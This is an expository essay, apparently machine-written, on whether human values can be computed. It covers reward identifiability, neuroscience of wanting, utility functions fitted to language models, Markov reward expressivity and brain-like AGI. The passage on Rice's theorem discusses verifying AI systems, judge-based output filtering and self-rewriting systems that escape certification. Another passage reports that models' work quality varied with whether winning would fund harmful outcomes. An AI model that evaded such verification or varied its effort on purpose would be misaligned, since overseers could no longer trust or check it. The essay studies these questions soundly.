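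### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Economists and machine-learning researchers usually assume a planner, then ask what they can learn about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that the two fields have been using the same model under different names, and that one ambiguity remains even with perfect data.

Suppose that Marta is either at home or at the river, and at each step she stays or goes to the other place. A reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much as a reward now. We can add these amounts to whatever rewards she really has:

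| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| stay at home | 0 |
| go from home to the river | −9 |
| stay at the river | +1 |
| go from the river to home | +10 |

If she goes to the river and comes straight back, the additions total −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. If she stays at the river for one step before returning, they total −9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 0. They total 0 for every plan that starts at home, so they never change what she does. An observer can't tell whether she simply likes the river or dreads setting out and is relieved to leave.

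In general, one can attach any number Φ to each situation (here 0 for home and 10 for the river) and write

new reward = old reward + Φ(now) − 0.9 × expected Φ(next)

Kang restates a theorem that no other ambiguity remains once the planner, the discount and how the environment works are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings and adds that rewards can also differ in cases that never occur. If nobody ever offers Marta a bribe to ignore pollution, her behaviour doesn't show how she would value the bribe.

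Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. Nobody has a comparable figure for what staying at home is worth to Marta. Changing the environment may help more. Once her bus to the river started breaking down half the time, she would be less willing to set out if setting out itself had a reward of −9 than if it did not.

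With fewer assumptions, less can be recovered from behaviour. If Marta stops going to the river, she may no longer care about it, think the clean-up is hopeless, or care less about the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together. Knowing one of these can help determine another. For example, if a serving player only wants to win the game, her choices can reveal what she believes about her chances.

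People are also still learning while others observe them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner who over time does about as well as if she had known the best policy from the start. In general, her behaviour reveals only which action she prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the others. Her behaviour would reveal more if she were noisily rational, but to be so in exactly the assumed way, she would already have to know the value of every option.

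Biases can be just as hard to detect. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from how well each choice seems to turn out. Suppose she mistakes a quarter of her failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then appears to succeed 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 55% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 70% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really succeed 55% and 70% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from their choices which of them is biased.

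Confirmation bias is different, because it depends on what the person already believes. An observer can test for it by making the person's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives the option up, whereas a biased person explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching without interfering could also reveal this bias. Their test works because they assume that both people want success and learn by the same known procedure. In real life, Marta might keep going to failed clean-ups because she is biased, or because she values the effort for its own sake.

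In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) suggest accepting that many rewards fit the evidence and choosing the option with the least bad worst case across them. If the evidence shows only that Marta prefers one plan to another by between 2 and 6 units, the safest estimate is 4, which can't be wrong by more than 2. This is sensible when the range is narrow, but it helps little in the café example, where the observer has to allow for both the possibility that she loves cake and the possibility that she hates it. If the only candidates were +1 and −1, the safest estimate would be 0, which matches neither.

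### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, and several pairs that produce the same behaviour would need different brains.

One can test whether the woman takes cake out of habit. Rats that have pressed a lever for food for long enough keep pressing it even after the food has made them ill. In 2004 Henry Yin and colleagues found that rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, did not develop this habit and pressed less once the food had lost its appeal. If the corresponding circuit does not drive the woman's choice, habit is a poor explanation of it. A perverse chooser would need a process that works out which dish is better and then reverses the answer. A good causal model of the woman's decision would show whether it involves such a process.

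It is hard to tell from behaviour or a brain scan whether a woman who eats cake just wants cake or wants to be healthy but is weak-willed. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters while they chose foods. In those who showed self-control, activity in one region at the front of the brain reflected both how tasty and how healthy they thought the food was. In the others, it reflected only taste. If that activity is what we mean by value, the others didn't value health when they chose. But they were on a diet, so the scans are equally consistent with the view that they valued health but this concern didn't reach the part of the brain that made the choice.

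Even the brain's reward system contains more than one candidate for what a person values. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant regions would not seek out food, yet still reacted with apparent pleasure when someone put sugar in their mouths. Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, which moves an animal towards something, from *liking*, which is the pleasure of having it. In addiction, a person can want a drug intensely but hardly like it.

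A complete model of Marta's brain might include what she likes, what she wants, what she has learned to expect and which of her wants she approves of. Neuroscientists could measure each of these, and once someone had specified which of them "value" refers to, there would be a factual answer to what she values. But we can't determine by measurement which one a machine should serve. Ku makes that choice openly in her program, which gives authority to the standards a person uses to decide what to value.

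Engineers can call a calculator's answer a malfunction because they know what its designer intended, but a brain had no designer. The nearest thing evolution has to a purpose is leaving descendants. That is plainly not Marta's purpose, so we can't use it to determine which of her choices are errors.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can put thousands of questions to a language model and also examine its internal states, so language models are a good test of what fitting a utility function can establish. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

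probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not the number attached to situations above. If x is 1 unit better than the alternative and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates from the utilities and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

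A good fit shows that a model's choices are orderly, but not that the model values anything. A program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would have no cycles in its choices and would fit perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence than a good fit. Larger models treated a gamble as worth about the average of its possible outcomes, and in open-ended questions the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal states. But a model might have such states because it predicts what a typical person would say.

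The exchange rates are less secure. The researchers asked which "state of the world" the model would prefer, so a model could take the question to be about which piece of news is better. One critic reran part of the experiment with GPT-4o and a smaller model, and stated in each option that the other group would die. Both models' preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Mazeika told other critics that his group had tried different phrasings and got very similar results. So the rankings may be fairly stable, but a figure like ten to one seems to depend heavily on the wording of the question.

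Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. The utilities they fitted to seven newer models predicted, on average, 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work in about 77% of comparisons.

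This is good evidence that a well-fitting utility function can fail to predict a different kind of behaviour. It doesn't show that the preferences are empty, because a conscientious translator also works equally hard for a client she likes and one she doesn't, and the models may not have treated the prize as real. The models did produce worse work when winning would have funded something harmful, so the stakes made some difference.

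Other researchers infer a model's preferences from its decisions instead of its stated preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would do, then work out which costs would best explain its decisions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that the team found only moderate coherence.

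Developers also use language models to estimate what a human user wants. Suppose a model estimates that Marta would pay €50 for a kayak and €30 for binoculars. To be consistent, it should estimate that she would pay €20 to exchange the binoculars for the kayak. If it estimates €35, no single utility function fits its answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this kind of consistency and concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise their judgments. An assistant that fits one anyway may attribute to Marta preferences that appear in neither her own statements nor the model's estimates.

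### Different routes to different ideals

Marta's considered ideals are harder to discover than her current values, because they may depend on the order in which she learns and reflects.

Suppose her moral views lie on a scale from 0, where only her sons count, to 1, where everyone counts equally, and she starts at 0.5. One argument moves her halfway from wherever she is towards 1, and another moves her halfway towards 0. If she hears the argument for impartiality first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she hears it second, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. Thinking longer doesn't settle her view, because if she keeps alternating between the arguments, she ends up swinging between about 0.33 and 0.67, and her final view depends on when she stops.

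Someone who weighs evidence by the rules of probability reaches the same conclusion about the facts whatever order the evidence arrives in. But order can matter when experiences and arguments change what she cares about, because that changes how she responds to the next argument.

The order of questions affects people's quick answers. In a 1980 American survey, about 55% of people said the United States should admit Communist reporters when interviewers asked this question first. About 75% said so when interviewers had first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. This is only weak evidence about people's ideals, because those who thought about both questions for long enough might come to agree, whichever question they heard first. Nobody has observed anyone complete the kind of reflection that would settle the matter.

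*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) argues that a person can't keep trying forever to match the self she would become under ideal conditions, and at some point has to create herself. If this is right, even a perfect simulation of Marta's brain could only list the ideals she would reach by each route. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on finding enough agreement among these ideals. Where they disagree, a machine that picked one would be choosing Marta's ideals for her.

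## Whether a program for values must be a utility or reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann looked for a person's reward function, and Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models. A program for values could be either kind of function, but it doesn't have to be, and many objections to computing human values apply only to these two forms. For example, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a developer who forced a language model to maximise a single utility function would make its thinking less flexible and push it towards loopholes. This may well be right, but it is an objection only to programs that maximise one number.

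### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a function can represent someone's preferences, including preferences between gambles, exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms.

- *Completeness*: given any two options, Marta prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
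- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

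Continuity lets us assign the numbers. Suppose we give a Saturday with her sons a utility of 1 and a Saturday spent ironing a utility of 0. If a Saturday at the river is as good to her as a 70% chance of seeing her sons and a 30% chance of ironing, its utility is 0.7. We could have started from any other two numbers, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers to freezing and boiling. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes the same point about rewards. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the rewards represent.

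The theorem doesn't require a utility function to be computable. A collector of computer programs might value a program at 1 if it would eventually stop and at 0 if it would run forever. His preferences would satisfy all four axioms, but no program could compute his utility function, because Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves results about utility functions without assuming that they are computable.

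### Programs that no utility function represents

A program can also make choices that no utility function represents. Here are two programs that choose between pairs of options.

| Options | Cyclic program | Incomplete program |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A |
| B or C | B | neither |
| A or C | C | neither |

A computer can run a program that chooses between two options by looking up the answer, even if the choices are cyclic, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. But no utility function can represent cyclic choices, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

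A sensible-looking rule can produce such a cycle. Let A be a 30% chance of €50, B a 38% chance of €45 and C a 46% chance of €40. The rule is to take the bigger prize unless the chances differ by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise to take the better chance. This gives the same choices as the cyclic program. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people choose between gambles in roughly this way, though later researchers have questioned how consistently they do it.

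*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) mentions an argument that human values may be uncomputable because they lead to contradictions. The cyclic program is a counterexample, because a computer can run it even though its choices contradict one another.

A defender of utility functions can reply that cyclic choices are mistakes. Someone who made them could start with A, pay a euro to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, and end up with A again, €3 poorer. This is a good reason to avoid cycles, but a program that has to match Marta's actual verdicts must also reproduce her mistakes.

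One could also keep the utility function by treating "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. But then every possible table of choices would have a utility function, so we would learn nothing about a person from knowing that they have one.

The incomplete program is a more serious problem for utility functions. We can't treat "neither" as a tie. If C tied with both A and B, then A and B would have the same utility, but the program chooses A over B. Options that are on a par, in Chang's sense, behave like this, and it is much less obvious that someone who finds two options on a par has made a mistake.

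Two utility functions together can represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, which a single function can't. Suppose one function assigns A, B and C the numbers 2, 1 and 3, and another assigns them 2, 1 and 0. A program that chooses an option only when both functions rank it higher will choose A over B and return "neither" for the other two pairs. The economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without the completeness axiom in 1962.

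### A task that no Markov reward expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward over time. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also assume that the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task that no Markov reward can express. The task has two states with the same two actions available in each, and only policies that choose different actions in the two states are acceptable. For example, suppose a robot travels between the north and south banks of a river, and on each visit it either collects litter or cuts weeds. The town wants both jobs done and doesn't mind which bank gets which.

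Let the reward on the north bank be *a* for litter and *b* for weeds, and on the south bank *c* for litter and *d* for weeds.

| North bank | South bank | Reward per round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| litter | weeds | a + d | yes |
| weeds | litter | b + c | yes |
| litter | litter | a + c | no |
| weeds | weeds | b + d | no |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, each earns the highest possible total, M, so the two unacceptable totals also add up to 2M. Since neither can be higher than M, both must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

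Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it only multiplies the rewards on the second bank by a fixed factor. Letting the acceptable policies earn different totals doesn't help either if both must still beat the other two, because two larger numbers can't have the same sum as two smaller ones.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that nearly every setting produced some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists.

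But the robot's task is easy to compute, since a program only has to check whether the two jobs differ. A reward can express it too if the robot remembers its last job, because the programmers can count that memory as part of the current state and give a reward of 1 whenever the new job is different. Whether a reward can express a task like this therefore depends on how much the state includes. For example, whether Marta ought to visit a patient today may depend on a promise she made yesterday. A reward based only on what she can see now would miss the promise, but a reward based on her whole present state could account for it, because that state includes her memory of the promise.

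### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward is enough if and only if these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. The utility of a history then has the form

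u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is one step of experience, h is what comes after it, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Suppose Marta values one afternoon 10 units more than another, and γ is 0.9 for a rainy morning. She must then value a rainy morning followed by the better afternoon 9 units more than the same morning followed by the worse one. The discount can't be negative, so no morning can reverse her ranking of the afternoons.

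The robot's task violates this fifth axiom. After litter on the north bank, weeds are better than litter on the south bank, but after weeds on the north bank, litter is better. Bowling and colleagues also consider someone who dislikes unpredictable totals. If chance has just given them 0, they want 1 next, and if it has given them 1, they want 0. Their ranking depends on the earlier result, and adding that result to the state again solves the problem.

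If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward can still express them, as long as it can depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this may require perfect memory of the history, which no limited agent has.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) specifies the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without confirming or refuting it. It answers the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing a person's goals from how the person pursues them. This is a fair reply when people's choices are cyclic, but a weaker one when their preferences are incomplete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to deny that any goals involve incomparable options.

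Goals with a limit attached can violate the independence axiom. For example, a taxi company might want to carry as many passengers as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above.

| Plan | Passengers | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 2 on average | +0.5 on average |
| B or C, by coin toss | 5 on average | 0 on average |

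The company prefers A to B because B is too dangerous. The independence axiom then requires the company to prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. But both coin tosses are safe enough on average, so the company prefers the second, which carries more passengers. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind and conclude that such goals don't always fit their definition of a goal. Their position is consistent, but their theorem then doesn't cover everything people call a goal.

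Later papers identify more goals that a Markov reward can't express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the system could do as well as what it does. For example, someone might want a robot to always be able to return to its base, even if it never does.

Combining people's values can cause the same problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers objectives that discount the future at different rates. Suppose one of Marta's sons counts each year half as much as the year before, and the other counts it 0.9 times as much. If she adds their values together, next year counts 0.7 times as much as this year, but year 11 counts about 0.9 times as much as year 10. If she redoes the calculation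 in year 10, with that year as the starting point, year 11 counts only 0.7 times as much as year 10, and she may abandon her plan. To stick to it, she has to remember when she made it.

Allowing more than one reward solves some of these problems. The town could give its robot one reward for litter and another for weeds, and require it to earn at least one of each per round trip. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, several rewards together can pick out any set of acceptable policies of the kind Abel and colleagues studied.

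A system can also do without rewards. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) starts from preferences between possible futures and gives conditions under which a best policy exists. Abel and Ho describe rewards as one of several languages for goals, along with logical conditions and programs that generate rewards. Values that don't fit one of these languages may still be computable.

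### Checking whether a program behaves well

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no general procedure can tell for every program whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Never giving a harmful answer is such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's code, such as its length.

Melo and colleagues explain the idea behind the proof by supposing that someone had a perfect checker for harmful programs. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, gives a harmful answer if the checker labels it safe, and behaves well if the checker labels it harmful. The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

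But this argument assumes a *judge*, a program that takes a situation and a response and returns whether the response is acceptable by human values. It shows that even with a perfect judge of single responses, nobody could write a program that certifies every possible AI system in advance. Because it assumes the judge exists, it can't show that such a judge is impossible.

The theorem also does not prevent developers from building particular systems that they can check. Melo and colleagues recommend systems that always halt, meaning they finish after a limited number of steps. If such a system takes inputs of a fixed length, a developer could in principle try every input and judge every response. With inputs of only 300 bits, however, that would take about 2 × 10^90 trials, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A developer could use less computation by running the judge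 on each response before the system gives it, and substituting a harmless response when the judge rejects it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that halting helps only with a fixed system. If a system can rewrite itself, people need a guarantee about whatever it turns into, and no general procedure can provide one. This is correct if the system may rewrite itself without restriction. Developers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, though Gumbau Mezquita counts that as a sacrifice.

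These are serious problems for anyone who wants to certify an AI system, but they aren't evidence that Marta's values can't be computed. Nobody has a general procedure for certifying what a person will do in every situation either, and people still make moral judgments.

### Whether exact moral calculation takes too long

A problem can be computable in principle and still take far too long to solve. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. Because some ingredients taste good separately but awful together, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads. Imagining one per second would take about 34 years, and each extra ingredient would double the time.

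Choosing the best combination of actions is just as hard if the actions affect one another. Stenseke surveys many problems that moral theories pose and finds most of them intractable. Even approximating the probable consequences of an act can be intractable, and no algorithm solves the general problem of planning without a time limit in a partly observable world. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

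He is probably right about perfection, but the same limits apply to people. If Marta has 30 possible tasks for her volunteers, she picks a few in a minute or two, so her brain isn't searching through all of the billion or so combinations. This doesn't prove that a program could do the same, since the physics of her brain might be uncomputable. But the time an exhaustive search would take doesn't rule out a program that matches her verdicts.

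Stenseke uses this to test theories of moral thinking. His Moral Tractability Thesis holds that moral judgment must be tractable for people, so a theory that requires impossibly long calculations is probably wrong about how people judge. He admits that applying his results to human morality is speculative, partly because people also rely on emotions and relationships, which his analysis omits.

Intractability matters more when a machine has to act on values than when it only has to represent them. It is easy to check whether a chess position is checkmate but very hard to find the best move. Similarly, a machine could represent perfectly how clean Marta wants the river to be and still be unable to find the best way to clean it.

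*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and calls the number of options "physically uncomputable", even when the task is only to find the best 500-word reply to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^2349 possible replies of that length, so no machine could compare them all. But language models write 500-word replies by choosing a small piece of text at a time, and their users rarely need the best possible one.

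### Ideals with no computable limit

Marta reaches her present verdicts in a limited time, but the process that would produce her considered ideals may never finish. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) compares the repeated reflection in Yudkowsky's proposal to the philosopher John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her principles to fit her judgments about cases, and her judgments to fit her principles, until they agree, though nothing guarantees that they will.

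A program can reach some answers only *in the limit*. For example, to report whether another program ever stops, it can print "no", run the other program, and change its answer to "yes" if that program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct. But as long as the answer is "no", we can't tell whether it is final. Computer scientists call such an answer *limit-computable*.

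*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a search can reach a *reflective oracle* in this way. This device answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, which makes it useful for modelling agents who reason about one another. Coherent extrapolated volition is similarly circular, because it depends on what each person would want after developing alongside everyone else.

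Marta's ideals might also be limit-computable. She could revise her views less and less often and eventually stop, with no sign that the last revision was final. Or she could keep changing her mind forever, in which case she would have no final ideals that a program could fail to compute.

The limit can be uncomputable only if the reflection never ends and the memory it uses has no bound. If Marta's brain is computable, so is what she would think after a thousand years of reflection under stated conditions. Endless reflection that followed fixed rules with a fixed amount of memory would eventually repeat itself, so a program could in principle find out whether her views settle. The argument therefore applies only to ideals that depend on endless reflection with ever more memory, and Marta couldn't reach those ideals herself.

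Programmers could also aim for something that doesn't depend on where reflection ends. *Position* (2026) objects that coherent extrapolated volition requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes first holding AI systems to accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because people need these for almost any set of goals. Anyone can already check some of this by comparing a system's claims with the facts. But these standards leave out most of what Marta cares about, and a system could meet them all without caring about the river.

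## What brain-like AGI research would have to make clear

Researchers who want to build a machine that learns and decides as a brain does, or to make such a machine safe, make several claims about it. None of these claims requires all of computationalism, and some require much less of it than others.

| Claim | Weakest thesis it needs |
|---|---|
| The machine could be as capable as a person | A program can compute the functions that make people capable |
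| Engineers could give it human-like motives | Computation realises values, at a grain that engineers can copy |
| People could tell it what they value | Values are recoverable |
| It would matter morally | Some view about consciousness or welfare |

Searle and Lerchner could accept the claim about capability, because it concerns only what the machine does. The claim about motives needs more, but no one has to know what the copied values are. The claim about moral importance doesn't depend on capability, since a machine much less capable than a person might still suffer. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* quotes Bernard Baars, who proposed a leading theory of consciousness, calling conscious computing "a hypothesis without a shred of evidence". Someone who agrees with him can still accept the other three claims.

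### Two routes to a safe machine

In *Two paths forward*, a post in his series last revised in January 2026, Byrnes describes two ways to build a brain-like AGI that people could live with.

On the *controlled AGI* route, programmers choose a goal and try to build a machine that pursues it. The goal might be to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, or to understand someone's deepest values and act on them. On the *social-instinct AGI* route, researchers work out which innate drives lead people to be kind and fair, then build those into the machine and leave out the nastier ones. They wouldn't know exactly what goals the machine would end up with, but they would trust the process that produced them.

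| What researchers would have to find out | Controlled AGI | Social-instinct AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity in the brain "value" refers to | yes | yes |
| Which innate drives make people social and moral | no | yes |
| How fine a copy of those drives has to be | no | yes |
| How much depends on upbringing and a body | partly, to choose training data | yes |
| Whether the values last as the machine learns | yes | yes |
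| What people value | only if that is the goal | no |

Byrnes thinks researchers should pursue both approaches, since methods for one could help with the other. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts because human instincts sometimes produce decent people, while nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

A brain-like AGI will probably have a different childhood from a human being, an incomplete set of human instincts and perhaps many more neurons, so we may not be able to predict its behaviour by looking at people. Byrnes therefore thinks its designers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and nobody has written one.

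### What "value" refers to in a brain

Programmers can't copy or set a machine's values until they know which part of the system contains them. The candidates include the brain's reward signal, its learned evaluations, and the pleasure of getting something. An experiment with salt shows why the choice matters.

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they were about to get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salt water while they needed it. If the rats had stored only a single number for how good the lever was, learned from past squirts, that number would still have been low.

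Byrnes's theory can accommodate this result because it says the brain learns to predict many things besides reward. He proposes circuits called *Thought Assessors*, which learn to use patterns in the learning subsystem to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, such as trigger goosebumps, crying or running away. One predicts how rewarding a thought will be, so it corresponds to the value function. If another had learned to predict salt from the lever, the steering subsystem could make the lever rewarding once the body ran short of salt.

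Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these circuits, and it mentions some supporting evidence from fruit flies. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where it learns associations. This is good evidence that a brain can train several evaluations separately, but we can't infer much from it about the number of circuits in a person.

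A satisfactory definition of "value" would name something measurable and predict choices in conditions the animal has never experienced, as the salt experiment required. Researchers could test a social motive the same way by teaching a mouse to avoid a signal that predicts crowding, keeping it alone for some days, and then seeing whether the signal attracts it at once. If it does, the value of company also depends on a current drive, and a machine that copied only the learned evaluation would lack that drive's effect.

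### Which drives make people social

Byrnes, in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, points out that researchers have written many papers on how reward signals change the brain, but few on what the brain rewards. For example, he wants to know what reward function, together with life experience, leads people to want revenge or to want to spend time with popular people.

He gives several reasons to expect an answer in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he notes that if programmers set the reward of MuZero, a program that learns to play games, to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and the search for company. The MuZero argument shows that such a learner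 needs a source of motivation, but it doesn't show that the source must be in the hypothalamus.

The main difficulty is still that genes can't contain rules about concepts people learn during their lives. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), his latest sketch of a solution, tries to explain how fixed circuits could respond to such concepts.

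1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and gentle touch. A Thought Assessor learns to predict them, and comes to signal "this is about a person" even when Marta is only thinking about her friend Ilse.
2. When Marta imagines that Ilse is disappointed, some of the patterns that make up her own disappointment briefly become active. Other Thought Assessors pick this up.
3. The steering subsystem combines the two signals with a third, which indicates whether the person is a friend or an enemy, and produces a reward or a penalty.

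Byrnes thinks that this machinery produces four kinds of reward.

| | What the other person feels in general | What the other person feels about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *sympathy*: their happiness is rewarding | *approval*: their admiration is rewarding |
| Enemy | *schadenfreude*: their misery is rewarding | *provocation*: their annoyance is rewarding |

We can put this very roughly as

reward = friendliness × imagined feeling

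where friendliness is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If Marta imagines a disappointment of −5, the reward is −5 when it is Ilse's and +5 when it belongs to a developer she hates. An engineer could keep friendliness positive for everyone, so that the machine never felt spite. Byrnes finds this tempting, but he worries that a machine with no capacity for an emotion might not be able to simulate it in other people, which step 2 requires.

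The sketch is ingenious but still mostly a hypothesis. Its harshest critics would be evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are right, Marta's cortex may have a built-in place for the concept "friend", and a machine with a copied hypothalamus and a blank cortex would lack some of her instincts.

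Another objection is that people mainly want status. One reader of Byrnes's work suggested that even people who love arguing about the truth choose their topics by subconsciously calculating what will bring them status. Byrnes replies that status is too abstract for genes to specify, and that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to despise them for it. Such cases suggest that status isn't the only motive, but someone could say that these people hope a different audience will admire them.

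The sketch also makes a testable prediction. Byrnes thinks the same circuits produce sympathy and the wish for approval, so people with weak sympathy should usually care less about approval. Someone who craves admiration but is indifferent to suffering would need a special explanation, such as a habit of not thinking about other people's pain. Byrnes plans to compare his theory with what psychologists know about personality differences. This seems a good test, provided he decides in advance which patterns would count against the theory.

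Experiments on mice can be more direct. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated certain hypothalamic neurons in male mice that normally attack pups, and the males groomed the pups instead. In 2025 Dulac's laboratory identified circuits that make isolated mice seek company. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a barrier, but not touch them, still behaved as if they had been alone. A programmer would need facts like this to know which input satisfies the drive. But nobody has done the same for fairness, and it isn't clear that mice have a sense of fairness.

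### What the map of the hypothalamus contains

Biologists have made good progress in listing the hypothalamus's parts. In 2018 Jeffrey Moffitt and colleagues found about 70 kinds of neuron in one region of the mouse hypothalamus and identified some that were active during parenting, mating and fighting. An atlas of the whole mouse hypothalamus followed in 2022, based on about 385,000 cells. In 2025 John Tadross and colleagues published one for the human hypothalamus, with more than 430,000 cells, and found some important differences from the mouse.

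Asterisk cites another result from 2023, that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types. We would expect this if many specific rules had evolved in these regions while the cortex relied on learning. We would also expect it if these regions had many different bodily functions to regulate, so the result is only modest support for Byrnes.

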